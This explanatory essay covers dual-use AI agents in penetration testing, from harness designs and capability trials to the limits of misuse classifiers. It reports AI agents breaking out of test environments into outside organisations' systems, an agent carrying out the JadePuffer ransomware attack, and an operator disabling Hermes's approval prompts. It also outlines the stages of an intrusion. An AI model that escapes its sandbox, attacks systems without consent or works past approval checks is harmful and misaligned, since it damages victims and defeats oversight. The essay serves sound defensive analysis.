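# The dual-use problem in agentic penetration testing: why permitted tests and attacks use the same techniques

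## What a penetration test is and what AI agents do in one

A penetration test is a permitted attempt to break into a computer system to find and report its weaknesses. The system's owner usually hires an outside firm to use a criminal's techniques within agreed limits. Since 2023, testers have used AI for a growing share of this work. An AI agent, meaning a model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools, can now run most of a test without a human operator. It can run most of an attack the same way, so security researchers call such agents dual-use, meaning that they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

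Regulators choose when some clients are tested. Under CBEST, a British scheme for banks and other financial firms, the regulators agree on a list of firms that they will ask to undergo a test, and they can also request one after an incident. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* lists four participants: the regulator, a control group inside the firm, a company that supplies intelligence about likely attackers, and the testing company.

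### One test, from agreement to report

Ashby Freight is a fictional haulage company with 300 employees, a website where customers book lorries, an office network and a warehouse system. Its insurer has asked for a penetration test, so Ashby's IT manager hires Joan Petrie, who works for a small security firm and uses an AI agent for much of the routine work.

Before testing starts, the two of them sign the rules of engagement, a written agreement that sets out scope, limits and contacts. The scope is the set of systems, methods and dates that Ashby has consented to. It covers the website, the office network and the warehouse system from 2 to 13 March. The payroll service is out of scope because a supplier runs it, and Ashby cannot give permission to test somebody else's computers. Petrie may not flood any system with traffic or trick employees with fake emails, and she may scan the warehouse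 system only between shifts. The last page lists the phone numbers to ring if something breaks.

Limits like these guard against real dangers. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, point out that even a large network scan, often the first step of a test, can slow critical services much as a deliberate flood of traffic would. For their test of a university network, they limited testers to twelve listed blocks of addresses and prohibited anything that might cause an outage, destroy data, lock users out of their accounts or deceive staff.

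The stages of a penetration test have fairly settled names. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, a published guide for the trade, and divides the work into reconnaissance, scanning, vulnerability discovery, exploitation, post-exploitation, persistence and exfiltration. At Ashby, the stages go like this.

Reconnaissance means collecting what an outsider can learn about the company, such as its web addresses and the names of its suppliers. In the scanning stage, Petrie's agent checks which services each machine in scope offers and finds a forgotten test copy of the booking site. In vulnerability discovery, it finds that the software on that copy is years old and has a published weakness. The agent then runs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the weakness. This gives it a shell, a command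 line from which it can run programs on the server. Post-exploitation means finding out how far an intruder could get from there. The agent finds a stored password, tries it on the office file server, which is in scope, and reaches the customer contracts. Petrie only demonstrates persistence (keeping access for later) and exfiltration (carrying data out), using a harmless marker file that she later removes.

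The file with the password also contains the address of the payroll service, where the password would probably work. An intruder would try it, but Petrie stops the agent, calls the IT manager and records the matter as an unproven risk. Her report lists each weakness with its evidence, its severity and a fix.

Three other activities resemble a penetration test. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) distinguishes it from a vulnerability assessment, which usually runs automatically and does not exploit the weaknesses it finds. A scan of Ashby would therefore only have listed an old version number. In a red-team exercise, the testers imitate a particular kind of attacker, often without the defenders' knowledge, so the client learns whether its staff would notice. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report weaknesses, and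 anyone who follows its published rules has permission to take part without being hired individually.

A capture-the-flag exercise is a game in which the player must find hidden information, usually on a machine built for the purpose. Many tests of AI hacking skill take this form. Finding a planted file is an imperfect substitute for taking control of a working server, and more recent trials have moved away from capture-the-flag exercises.

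### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits, and returns the results of its actions. For *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately simple harness whose parts are easy to see.

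The instructions, a few sentences long, told the model that it was an experienced tester, that "all penetration activities are authorized", and that it should obtain a shell on the server at a given address. The model had three tools: a network scanner, a program that identifies the software behind a website, and Metasploit, a public collection of ready-made exploits. In each round, the model read the latest results, wrote a plan and named its next action. The harness turned that text into a command, ran it, and returned the output, including any error messages. This continued until the model obtained a shell or ran out of time. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, the harness kept the last three rounds in full and had the model summarise everything earlier.

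More elaborate harnesses divide the work. ARTEMIS, which Lin and colleagues built for their university test, has a supervisor that assigns tasks to sub-agents, up to eight of which ran at once in the trial. A separate module checks each finding before submission. When a scan turns up something promising, a sub-agent starts on it immediately while the others carry on, whereas a human tester has to remember to come back to it.

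How much an agent does without being asked is a design choice. Shahriar and colleagues distinguish four levels. At level 0 the system only makes recommendations, and at level 1 it assists a human operator. At level 2 it does parts of the work independently but waits for approval at critical points. At level 3 it plans and acts from beginning to end with little or no human intervention. The same model can work at level 1 or level 3, depending on whether a person approves its actions before they happen. Petrie runs her agent at level 2 and approves every exploit herself.

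### From advice to autonomous operation

In 2023, AI mostly gave advice during penetration tests. A tester described the situation to a chatbot, read its suggestion and typed the command. In the trials reported in *PentestGPT* (2023), a paper on an early tool of this kind, GPT-4 completed 5 of 13 practice targets and none of the hard ones. The following February, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024) presented an agent that could act without a person entering its commands. Using GPT-4, it broke into eleven of fifteen test websites within five tries each, without being told their weaknesses. GPT-3.5 managed one, and every open-source model in the study failed on all fifteen.

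Happe and colleagues credit the next advances to two changes in the models. During 2024 developers made it much easier for a model to call outside programs, and in early 2025 they released reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Research prototypes then began to match junior testers. A new generation of models arrived around November 2025, and the success rate of one existing research agent, cochise, rose by a factor of 16 to 25. By March 2026 Amazon was selling an autonomous testing service.

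Some of these gains may come from newer models rather than better harnesses. Dhakal (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, finds that newer models substantially improve the performance of the same harness, and argues that anyone who announces a better design should first run a plain agent on the same model for comparison. That recommendation seems right. The finding also means that an old, freely available harness becomes both more useful and more dangerous when someone runs it with a newer model.

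### How capable agents are

The most realistic comparison of agents with human testers is still the one by Lin and colleagues. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to test about 8,000 machines at a large research university, with the permissions of an ordinary student. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work. The agents worked on the same network under the same rules. One of them, ARTEMIS, ran for sixteen hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. All the agents stayed within scope, and a member of the team watched every agent session and could end it by killing the program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection.

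Each finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity. Severity points ranged from 8 for a critical weakness to 1 for a purely informational finding. A tester who confirmed a weakness without exploiting it did not get the points for the exploit's difficulty and had a fifth of that number deducted.

| Tester | Rank | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
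| ARTEMIS with several models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

Three of these rows have the same model in different harnesses, and their scores range from 53.2 down to 19.4, so in 2025 the harness affected the score considerably. The two ARTEMIS rows show that the model mattered too. Two other harnesses found nothing because their models refused the task, although the same models never refused when run in ARTEMIS.

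In their abstract, Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. ARTEMIS also made mistakes that a professional would be unlikely to make. It reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page, and it missed a serious weakness that eight of the ten professionals found, because reaching it required clicking through a graphical interface. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on when their browsers would not load the page.

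Ten people are too few for firm statistics, and the scoring rewarded difficult exploits more than a paying client would. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The ranking shows that an agent could do the job at a professional level in 2025, but it is much weaker evidence that one would have got past defenders who were trying to stop it.

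Luo and colleagues used purpose-built servers instead of a live network so that they could test at a larger scale. They built 300 servers, ten for each of 30 published vulnerabilities that let an intruder run commands remotely. Each server also ran one or three secure services as decoys. Each of 19 models had three attempts per server, with a limit such as 40 minutes or 40 steps, and needed only one success to be counted as getting in. The weakest model got into 10.7% of the servers in the harder group, which had three decoys. The strongest, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got into 69.3% of the servers with one decoy and 68.7% of those with three, so the extra decoys made little difference to its results.

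In the trial, models that scored higher on a broad test of model skill also succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.886 for the servers with one decoy and 0.830 for those with three. The models did not need special training in breaking into servers, because a model that reasons and uses tools well picks up that ability too. Gemini also exploited a weakness that became public in April 2025, three months after its training data ended, because Metasploit already contained the exploit and the model recognized that it applied. The trial measured only the first foothold, with no defenders and only known weaknesses, and the rule of one success in three makes the models look somewhat more capable than they are.

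Agents were long weakest at the stages after the initial foothold. Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that agents handle single stages well but lose track between them (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*). Agents file a password under the wrong machine, rely on a route that no longer exists, or take plausible output as proof that an action worked. On one benchmark in the review, the end-to-end success rate was 31%. Yet a research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while its best rival managed 3, so the problem was fixable. The reviewers also recommend that an agent record where each password came from, who owns it and where the agent may try it. Petrie's agent would have needed such a record when it found the payroll address.

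This description is largely out of date for the newest models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute then built harder simulations. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for the hardest, a network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but both of the company's Astra models did so without human help in every run they completed.

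Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, which is less than an hour of a professional's time costs at Lin and colleagues' rate. The institute had the models' cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Even so, the model got through the network in all twelve runs, so it is no longer losing track of the task between stages, and the figures from 2025 are best read as a lower bound.

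### How many testers use them

Professional penetration testers have adopted AI quickly but still make little use of autonomous agents. CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security firms, surveyed 62 providers in 19 countries for *AI in Penetration Testing* (2026). It found that 69% use AI somewhere in their penetration tests and 76% had increased their use over the past year. They mostly use it for work that a person can check afterwards. "The AI guard rail is me," one participant said in a CREST discussion in February. By task, the report's figures are 47% for writing reports, 44% for scanning and listing services, and 9% for autonomous testing by agents.

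Providers are even more cautious where regulators are involved. CREST's second study, from November, focused on finance and covered 26 providers of threat-led tests, which imitate particular attackers. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, reports that 81% of them use AI beyond experiments. But none of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question lets AI test autonomously, and only one commercial provider does. Scope and operational control were among the top three risks for 68%, and 62% said that autonomous actions need the client's explicit approval. Both samples are small, and firms that seek accreditation may well be more careful than other firms.

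Attackers have no client to ask and no accreditation to lose. Happe and colleagues cite JadePuffer, in July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model performed entirely by itself. An agent of that kind on Ashby's network would scan the same machines as Petrie's agent, find the same forgotten server and try the same password, because the network's weaknesses would be the same. A record of its commands would closely match the record from Petrie's test, at least as far as the payroll service, so telling the test from an attack up to that point would require information beyond the commands.

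## Why permitted testers and attackers use the same techniques

Ashby's insurer wants to know whether a criminal could reach the company's customer contracts from the internet. Petrie's agent shows that one could by reaching them through an old server and a stored password. This result is useful because a criminal could take the same route, so Ashby is paying in part for Petrie's record to overlap with an intruder's.

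### The argument from realism

A penetration test is evidence about real attacks only to the extent that the tester does what attackers do. If Petrie had tried to get into Ashby's network with a technique that no attacker ever used, Ashby would have learned nothing about its exposure to criminals, whether she succeeded or failed. If she had been forbidden to do something attackers do, such as trying a stored password on a second machine, she would have stopped at the forgotten server, and her report would have left out the route to the contracts.

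Under rules of engagement, testers already give up some of this information for safety. Petrie may not send fake emails, so her test cannot show whether Ashby's staff would fall for one. Some limits lose very little information, because a tester needs to use the attacker's methods but not achieve the attacker's results. If Petrie can copy a harmless marker file out of the network unnoticed, a criminal could probably do the same with the contracts.

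Testers could also label their traffic so that defenders can recognise it. That would do no harm in Petrie's test, which Ashby's IT manager knows about, but in a red-team exercise it would reveal the testers and ruin the result. An attacker who learned the label could copy it.

Testers and attackers also face the same software. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) cites industry figures that over 90% of the Global Fortune 1000 companies manage their logins mainly with Microsoft's Active Directory. A tester who has learned its common misconfigurations at one client looks for them at the next, and a criminal can do the same with each new victim. The paper also reviews reports of misuse from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and finds that attackers used language models to speed up their work rather than to create new methods of attack.

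### The stages side by side

The table lists the seven stages of a test and each side's reasons for the same action. The last column gives the number of papers in which Shahriar and colleagues found an agent that covers that stage. They read the methods of every paper on a security application and counted each agent at every stage it covered.

| Stage | Action | Tester's reason | Attacker's reason | Papers |
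|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Collect public information about the company | Show what outsiders can learn | Choose a way in | 35 |
| Scanning | Check which services each machine offers | List what the client has to secure | Find a neglected machine | 22 |
| Vulnerability discovery | Look for weaknesses in those services | Decide what needs fixing | Decide what to exploit | 52 |
| Exploitation | Use a weakness to gain access | Prove that the weakness is real | Get in | 50 |
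| Post-exploitation | Look for passwords and try other machines | Measure how far one weakness leads | Reach something valuable | 13 |
| Persistence | Set up a way to return | See whether defenders find it | Keep access after a restart or repair | 2 |
| Exfiltration | Move data out of the network | See whether anyone notices | Sell the data or threaten to publish it | 3 |

Far fewer studies cover the stages after exploitation. Shahriar and colleagues attribute this to ethical concerns about autonomous malware and to the difficulty models have had staying hidden for long periods. Most of the research therefore covers stages where a tester does everything an attacker does and has no harmless substitute, such as leaving a marker file.

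### A catalogue that serves both sides

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. A tactic is an attacker's aim at some point in an intrusion, such as persistence, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Each technique has a number, so analysts at different companies can describe an incident in the same terms. The entry for GTG-1002, an espionage campaign of September 2025, lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, with a sentence or two on how the attackers used each.

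A list like that can also serve as a test plan. A red team imitating the group can try each technique on the client's network while the client checks which attempts raise an alarm. One technique on the list is searching stored files for passwords and similar secrets, which is how Petrie's agent got from the forgotten server to the contracts. Threat-led tests of banks also imitate the techniques of real attackers.

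Researchers who build offensive tools also work from the catalogue. Shahriar and colleagues describe MalGEN, a multi-agent system that writes malware so that defenders can study it and test their products. Each sample used 11.3 ATT&CK techniques on average, and about half of the samples got past every scanner on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. An ATT&CK number therefore describes an action well but doesn't show whether anyone permitted it.

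### How many security agents are dual-use

Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers and counted 113 systems that apply agents to security work. They judged that 60 of these, or 53.1%, have capabilities that are "directly offensive or broadly dual use". The count does not show whether the systems have been misused.

The "about half" figure also depends on how widely one draws the category. Shahriar and colleagues discuss penetration-testing agents such as PentestGPT under this heading, along with bug finders such as ChatAFL, which sends unusual sequences of messages to network software to see what goes wrong. The maker of that software could run ChatAFL for years solely to find and fix its own bugs. According to the survey, attackers and defenders both reason about how systems fail. Many defensive tools would also fit that definition, so "about half" is best read as a rough figure for systems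 whose offensive use is fairly direct.

Most people who build such systems know this. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, examined the papers on 15 research prototypes and found that 13 mentioned ethics and 10 released their code or other materials. The most common justification, in 60% of cases, was that defenders must prepare for attackers with the same tools. This applies the argument from realism to a whole field instead of one client. In 20% of cases, some of which also used the first justification, the researchers argued that their prototype was not yet good enough for real attacks. The paper on Incalmo used both arguments. Its ethics statement said that the system had only five exploits, although the system had successfully attacked networks modelled partly on real incidents. The second justification was bound to fail as prototypes improved,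 and two cases from July 2026 suggest that it no longer holds.

### JadePuffer

Ransomware is malicious software that makes data unusable so that the attacker can demand payment. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), written for the security company Sysdig, is the original account of the JadePuffer attack. Sysdig gave the operator that name.

The attack started on a server running Langflow, an open-source program for building AI applications, which had a published weakness from 2025. The agent then took steps that Petrie would recognise from her own work. It listed the machine's details and searched it for passwords and access keys. It also scanned the internal network, tried default passwords on the services it found, and set the server to contact the attackers every 30 minutes.

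The real target was a separate database server. The agent logged in there with an administrator's password, though Sysdig could not establish where the password came from. It then tried to create an account for itself on a connected service. When the new account's login failed, the agent sent a correct fix 31 seconds later. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note, and then deleted whole databases.

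The attack did not work well as extortion. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The payment address in the ransom note appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have repeated it from its training data, although the address also belongs to an active wallet. The agent wrote in a code comment that the deleted data was backed up on another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

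Clark's main evidence that an agent was in charge is the speed of such repairs and the explanatory comments throughout more than 600 separate pieces of code. People rarely write such comments for commands they will use once. This evidence is convincing, but Clark clarifies in ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* that a person set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chose the victim. JadePuffer was therefore less independent than suggested by Happe and colleagues, who describe the operation as the work of a language model alone. Later in July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, the operator returned to the same Langflow server with a new program that targeted about 180 file types, including trained AI models.

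### Thailand's finance ministry

The other case is espionage against Thailand's Ministry of Finance. It became known because the attackers left their own server open. The security company Hunt.io and Bob Diachenko, a security researcher and journalist, found 585 files there between 9 and 13 July (*Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, 2026). The files included exploits, stolen passwords, scripts written for the ministry's systems and the logs of an AI agent called Hermes.

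Hermes is a general-purpose, open-source agent. It normally asks for approval before it runs a dangerous command, but the operator had switched to "YOLO" mode, which turns off these requests. Five log files record the agent's actions. It ran LinPEAS, a public script that lists ways for an ordinary user to gain administrator rights, and searched the machine for programs that might help it gain those rights. It also searched a website directory that held office documents and personnel records.

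Every action in those five logs could also be part of a normal penetration test. An analyst who had only the logs, without the stolen passwords and disguised malware on the same server, would have had no good way to tell whether they recorded a test or an attack. The logs show only that the agent explored machines the attackers could already access. This is a narrower claim than the headline findings, which describe the attack as "largely driven" by Hermes. How the attackers first got in remains unknown. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reports that the ministry has not publicly acknowledged the incident.

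Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated another campaign run with Hermes, this time using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This campaign was also discovered by accident, when the agent started a file server in its own home directory and exposed the whole operation.

### The differences that remain

JadePuffer did several things that Petrie would never do, so there is reason to think that attacks and permitted tests can be told apart at some point. Extortion is the clearest case, because no tester threatens a client for money, and a ransom note identifies an attack to anyone who reads it. But JadePuffer's victim could read the note only after the agent had encrypted the records and deleted the originals.

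Signs of extortion can still help investigators tell an attack from a permitted test. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes a laboratory in which someone used AI to develop malware that gets past endpoint detection, software that watches computers for signs of an intruder. A red team might want such a laboratory too, so the techniques alone did not settle whether this one was used for permitted testing or for attacks. SendTech Times, in what appears to be an account of the same toolkit, reports that investigators changed their assessment after they found logs that mentioned a ransom note, and several organisations on a site where a ransomware group lists its victims.

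Deliberate destruction distinguishes attackers from testers almost as well. Testers sometimes break things by accident, but they have no reason to delete a client's only copy of its records. A red team can rehearse a ransomware attack by encrypting dummy files it put there itself.

Theft is harder to judge because proving access can look like the start of a theft. Petrie's agent had to open the file server to show that the contracts were accessible. Hermes listed the ministry's personnel files, and Hunt.io and Diachenko found no evidence that any had left the network. At that point the two agents had done much the same thing. A large transfer of real data to a server outside the client's control would be strong evidence of an attack, but it would come only at the end of the theft.

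Concealment is much weaker evidence of an attack than it seems. The attackers in Thailand gave their malware the names of ordinary system processes and disguised a remote-control script as a cache file. Red teams also use such disguises, since part of their job is to find out whether defenders can see through them. Happe and Cito note that ransomware groups can also abuse the control software made for these exercises. Some sellers vet their customers, but anyone can download comparable open-source programs. Hiding would count against Petrie, because her client knows about the test and has not asked for secrecy, but only someone who knows the terms of her engagement could tell.

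Agents write reports for attackers as well as for professional testers. According to MITRE's entry on GTG-1002, the attackers' agent documented the services, passwords and data it found at each phase. Testers and attackers also both clean up. Petrie removes her marker file, and JadePuffer's agent deleted a test table and temporary files after it had finished with them. A tester's report differs in that it goes to the system's owner, but only after the test is over.

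Agents do add one new kind of evidence, because they tend to explain their actions. JadePuffer's code contained the comment "High-ROI databases to drop", where ROI means return on investment. Clark argues that defenders can use such remarks to recognise an attacker's intentions. They can, but this one appeared when the destruction was already under way. An agent's explanations also depend on what its operator has told it, so an agent told that the job is a permitted test will probably describe its actions that way.

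A demand for money, deliberate destruction and the removal of real data for the intruder's own use reliably distinguish an attack from a permitted test, but all of them appear after the break-in. They are still a sound basis for a control, because no permitted test needs an agent to destroy a client's only records or demand a ransom. A developer can forbid both and very rarely block legitimate actions. Such a rule would limit the damage from an intrusion but not prevent it. A rule against scanning or exploitation could prevent the intrusion, but it would also stop Petrie.

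### Whether agents differ from older dual-use tools

Testers and criminals have used the same tools for decades. Metasploit, the public collection of exploits, is a standard example, and the files from the Thai case included one of its modules alongside the Hermes logs. Happe and colleagues argue that agents are nevertheless a new kind of tool, because they are indeterminate in three ways at once.

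The first difference is that a model may choose different actions on each run, whereas Metasploit gives much the same result each time someone runs it with the same settings. The reasons a model gives for its actions may also be made up afterwards. A user can also replace the model years after the harness was published, without the harness author's approval.

An agent's impact is also open-ended. An ordinary exploit attacks one weakness in one product, so its author can warn the manufacturer and wait for a repair before publishing. An agent has a goal and a set of tools that aren't tied to one product, so there is no particular manufacturer to warn. It can also attack the wrong target, for example by mistaking hidden text on a website for an instruction to attack another site. In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into the systems of outside organisations.

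Finally, agentic tools change who can carry out a complicated attack. Doing so used to require skill, and professional training usually included some ethics. Someone who rents access to a model by the hour can now do so without the skill or the training.

Happe and colleagues accept that each limit agents remove was already missing from some earlier tool. Fuzzers, which feed unusual input to a program to find bugs, make unpredictable discoveries, but their output is only a list of findings. A network scan in a power plant can have unpredictable and even catastrophic effects, but few people can reach the plant's network. Metasploit gave many more people access to exploits, but its set of modules was limited and a person chose the target. In each case, the remaining limits made up for the missing one. Happe and colleagues argue that agents remove all of these limits at once, and they know of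 no earlier offensive tool that did so.

Happe and Cito have changed their minds. In their 2025 paper on ethics, they held that agents resemble generic attack tools and that researchers could publish them in the same way. They thought greater autonomy called for precautions such as human approval rather than secrecy. A year later, with Wachter, they recommended that companies keep models with offensive abilities behind controlled access and verify who their customers are, although they still favoured open models for defenders.

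The comparison with Metasploit partly supports their newer view. In the trial by Luo and colleagues, the agents used Metasploit, and the model judged which exploit fitted which server, as a trained person used to do. JadePuffer's 31-second repair is another example of this. Metasploit already let people use exploits they could not write, and agents extend this to people who also could not choose or correct them.

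Other parts of the argument are weaker. Happe and colleagues present the three properties as independent, but the first two are closely connected because they explain the open-ended impact partly by the unpredictable behaviour. Both also depend on the harness. An agent that can reach only Ashby's listed machines may behave unpredictably within them, but it can do far less damage elsewhere. Neither July case shows a beginner at work. A person prepared JadePuffer's attack, and the operators in Thailand had custom malware for two operating systems and scripts that named the ministry's internal machines. In both cases, agents saved work for people who already had some skill. These attacks are not evidence that unskilled people can now do the same, although that is plausible given how capable the newest models are.

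Human approval, the precaution that Happe and Cito recommended in 2025, does not restore the old limits on who can attack. Among the systems that Shahriar and colleagues could classify, 39 of the 47 offensive ones already ran with little or no human intervention, compared with 5 of the 35 defensive ones. An approval step would help an honest operator such as Petrie, who knows the scope and can stop her agent before it tries the payroll service. As Happe and colleagues point out, it offers no protection against a malicious operator, who can approve an attack on a company that never agreed to one. The operator in Thailand did not have to approve anything, because Hermes came with a setting that turned off its approval requests.

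## What a filter can infer from requests and actions

An AI company hosts the model behind Petrie's agent, so every instruction the model receives and every command it proposes passes through the company's computers. The company can check this traffic with a classifier, a separate AI system that labels requests or actions and can block them. The operator in Thailand turned off Hermes's approval requests, but Petrie cannot turn off this check. The company has never read her contract with Ashby, so it has to infer from the traffic whether she is a tester or an intruder.

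### How evidence changes the odds

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. Suppose that 1% of the sessions in which people use an agent to break into computers are malicious. The odds that any one session is malicious are then 1 to 99. To take account of something that happens in the session, one multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how often that thing happens in malicious sessions divided by how often it happens in legitimate ones:

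odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

For example, if agents tried a stored password on a second machine in 30% of malicious sessions and 10% of legitimate ones, the likelihood ratio for that action would be 3. Observing it would raise the odds that a session is malicious from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3%. If the action occurred in 30% of both, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay at 1:99.

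The same reasoning applies to the complete record of a session. If every possible record were equally common in permitted and unpermitted work, the ratio would always be 1, and a company that read every command would learn nothing about whether the work was permitted. An analyst with only the five Hermes logs from Thailand would have learned almost nothing about permission from them.

The ratio can differ from 1 even when testers and intruders share techniques, because each side may use them at different rates. Petrie and an intruder can both scan a network, but if testers tend to work through every machine in scope while intruders go straight for the valuable ones, a filter can use that difference. Clients want realistic tests, which makes testers behave more like intruders, though not identically.

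### A limit on every filter

Statisticians have a measure of how far apart two patterns of behaviour are, the total variation distance. Let p(x) be the share of legitimate sessions that produce the record x, and q(x) the share of malicious sessions that do. The distance d is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs, over all possible records:

d = ½ × Σ |q(x) − p(x)|

It is 0 if the two groups behave identically and 1 if no record ever occurs in both.

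A filter divides all possible records into those it blocks and those it lets through. Its detection rate is the share of malicious sessions it blocks, and its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate sessions it blocks. The largest possible gap between the two rates comes from blocking exactly those records that are more common among malicious sessions. That gap is the sum of all the positive differences between q and p. Since the shares in each group add up to 1, the positive and negative differences must cancel out, so the positive ones make up half of the total. In other words, the largest possible gap is d, and for every filter:

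detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ d

Blocking some records at random does not help, because the result is only an average of filters that already obey the limit.

In a hypothetical example, a company handles 100,000 sessions that involve breaking into systems, of which 1,000 are malicious and 99,000 legitimate, and the distance between the two groups is 0.2. To stop 90% of the attackers, or 900 sessions, its filter must have a false-positive rate of at least 70% (90% minus 20%), so it also blocks at least 69,300 legitimate sessions. At that minimum, the odds that a blocked session is malicious are 1 to 77, hardly better than the 1 to 99 odds among all sessions.

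The table gives the best possible result for the same 100,000 sessions at several distances, again with 90% of attackers stopped.

| Distance | Lowest false-positive rate | Legitimate sessions blocked | Malicious share of all blocked sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% | 69,300 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 39,600 | 2.2% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 9,900 | 8.3% |
| 0.89 | 1% | 990 | 47.6% |

Even in the last row, where the two groups behave very differently, more than half of the blocked sessions are legitimate, because there are 99 legitimate sessions for every malicious one.

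Real filters may do worse than the table, depending on how malicious and legitimate sessions differ. Suppose that 20% of malicious sessions contain a ransom demand, that no legitimate session does, and that the other 80% of malicious sessions look exactly like permitted tests. The distance is again 0.2. A filter can now stop 200 attackers without blocking any testers. But to stop 900, it would also have to catch 700 of the 800 attackers who look like testers, which would mean blocking 87.5% of all sessions that look like tests, including 86,625 legitimate ones.

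The 0.2 figure is not an estimate of the real distance. Measuring that distance would take a large sample of sessions in which someone had checked whether the user had permission, and AI companies do not normally have that information. Attackers can also deliberately reduce the distance by copying testers' wording and habits.

### What would widen the distance

A better filter can detect differences that an older one missed, but the information it receives still limits how well it can tell permitted tests from attacks. The company can raise that limit only by learning more about each session. Extra information never lowers the limit, because the filter can ignore it.

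One source of further information is a longer history. If one in five of an attacker's sessions contained a ransom demand, and the sessions were independent of each other, then ten sessions would include at least one demand in 89% of cases. This is the best case, because n independent sessions, each with distance d, have a combined distance of at most 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. If d is 0, the combined distance is also 0, however many sessions the company examines. But real sessions are connected, and the connections can be informative. For example, a tester might spend two weeks on one client, while a criminal might try forty unrelated companies in an afternoon.

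Histories also matter because an attacker can split harmful work into parts that look harmless one by one. In November 2026, Anthropic began a public test of a system that looks for misuse spread across many requests, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). The system is meant for business customers whose agreements prevent Anthropic from keeping their conversations, so the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage. By default, the customer also carries out any human review, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Customer review could help Petrie, because her firm can look up her contract with Ashby and Anthropic cannot. It would be much less useful if the firm itself were the attacker. The intrusion may also be over before the history is long enough to reveal it.

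The target is another source of information. Petrie's commands contain the addresses of Ashby's machines, but an address alone does not show who has agreed to a test. A link between the address and its owner's consent would be far more informative than any detail of the commands. Companies can already use weaker clues. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, explains that the filters allow users to look for weaknesses in source code but not in compiled programs. Source code is the text that programmers write, and the maker of a product always has it. People who study only the compiled version are more often outsiders, so Anthropic treats such work as more likely to be offensive. This clue is imperfect because anyone can read the source code of open-source software, and some defenders have to examine compiled programs too.

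The third source of evidence is the user's account. A verified identity or a long record of honest work is much harder to fake than the wording of a request, which an attacker can change in seconds. If only one in 10,000 users in a group were malicious, the odds that a member was malicious would start at 1 to 9,999. Behaviour equally likely from testers and attackers would not change those odds, and the company could let these users do things that it blocks for everybody else. Some AI companies relax their safeguards for users they have vetted.

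### Anthropic's four categories

Without such information, a company can still decide what to block based on the kind of work. Anthropic did this for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5 but has stricter safeguards, because Fable is available to everyone and Mythos only to selected users. Anthropic trained Fable's classifiers to sort cybersecurity work into four categories.

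| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, destroying data, hiding from security software, moving stolen data out | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, moving from one machine to another | Block it until there are better ways to limit access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding weaknesses that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
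| Benign use | Secure coding, installing repairs, log analysis, incident response | Allow it, apart from accidental blocks |

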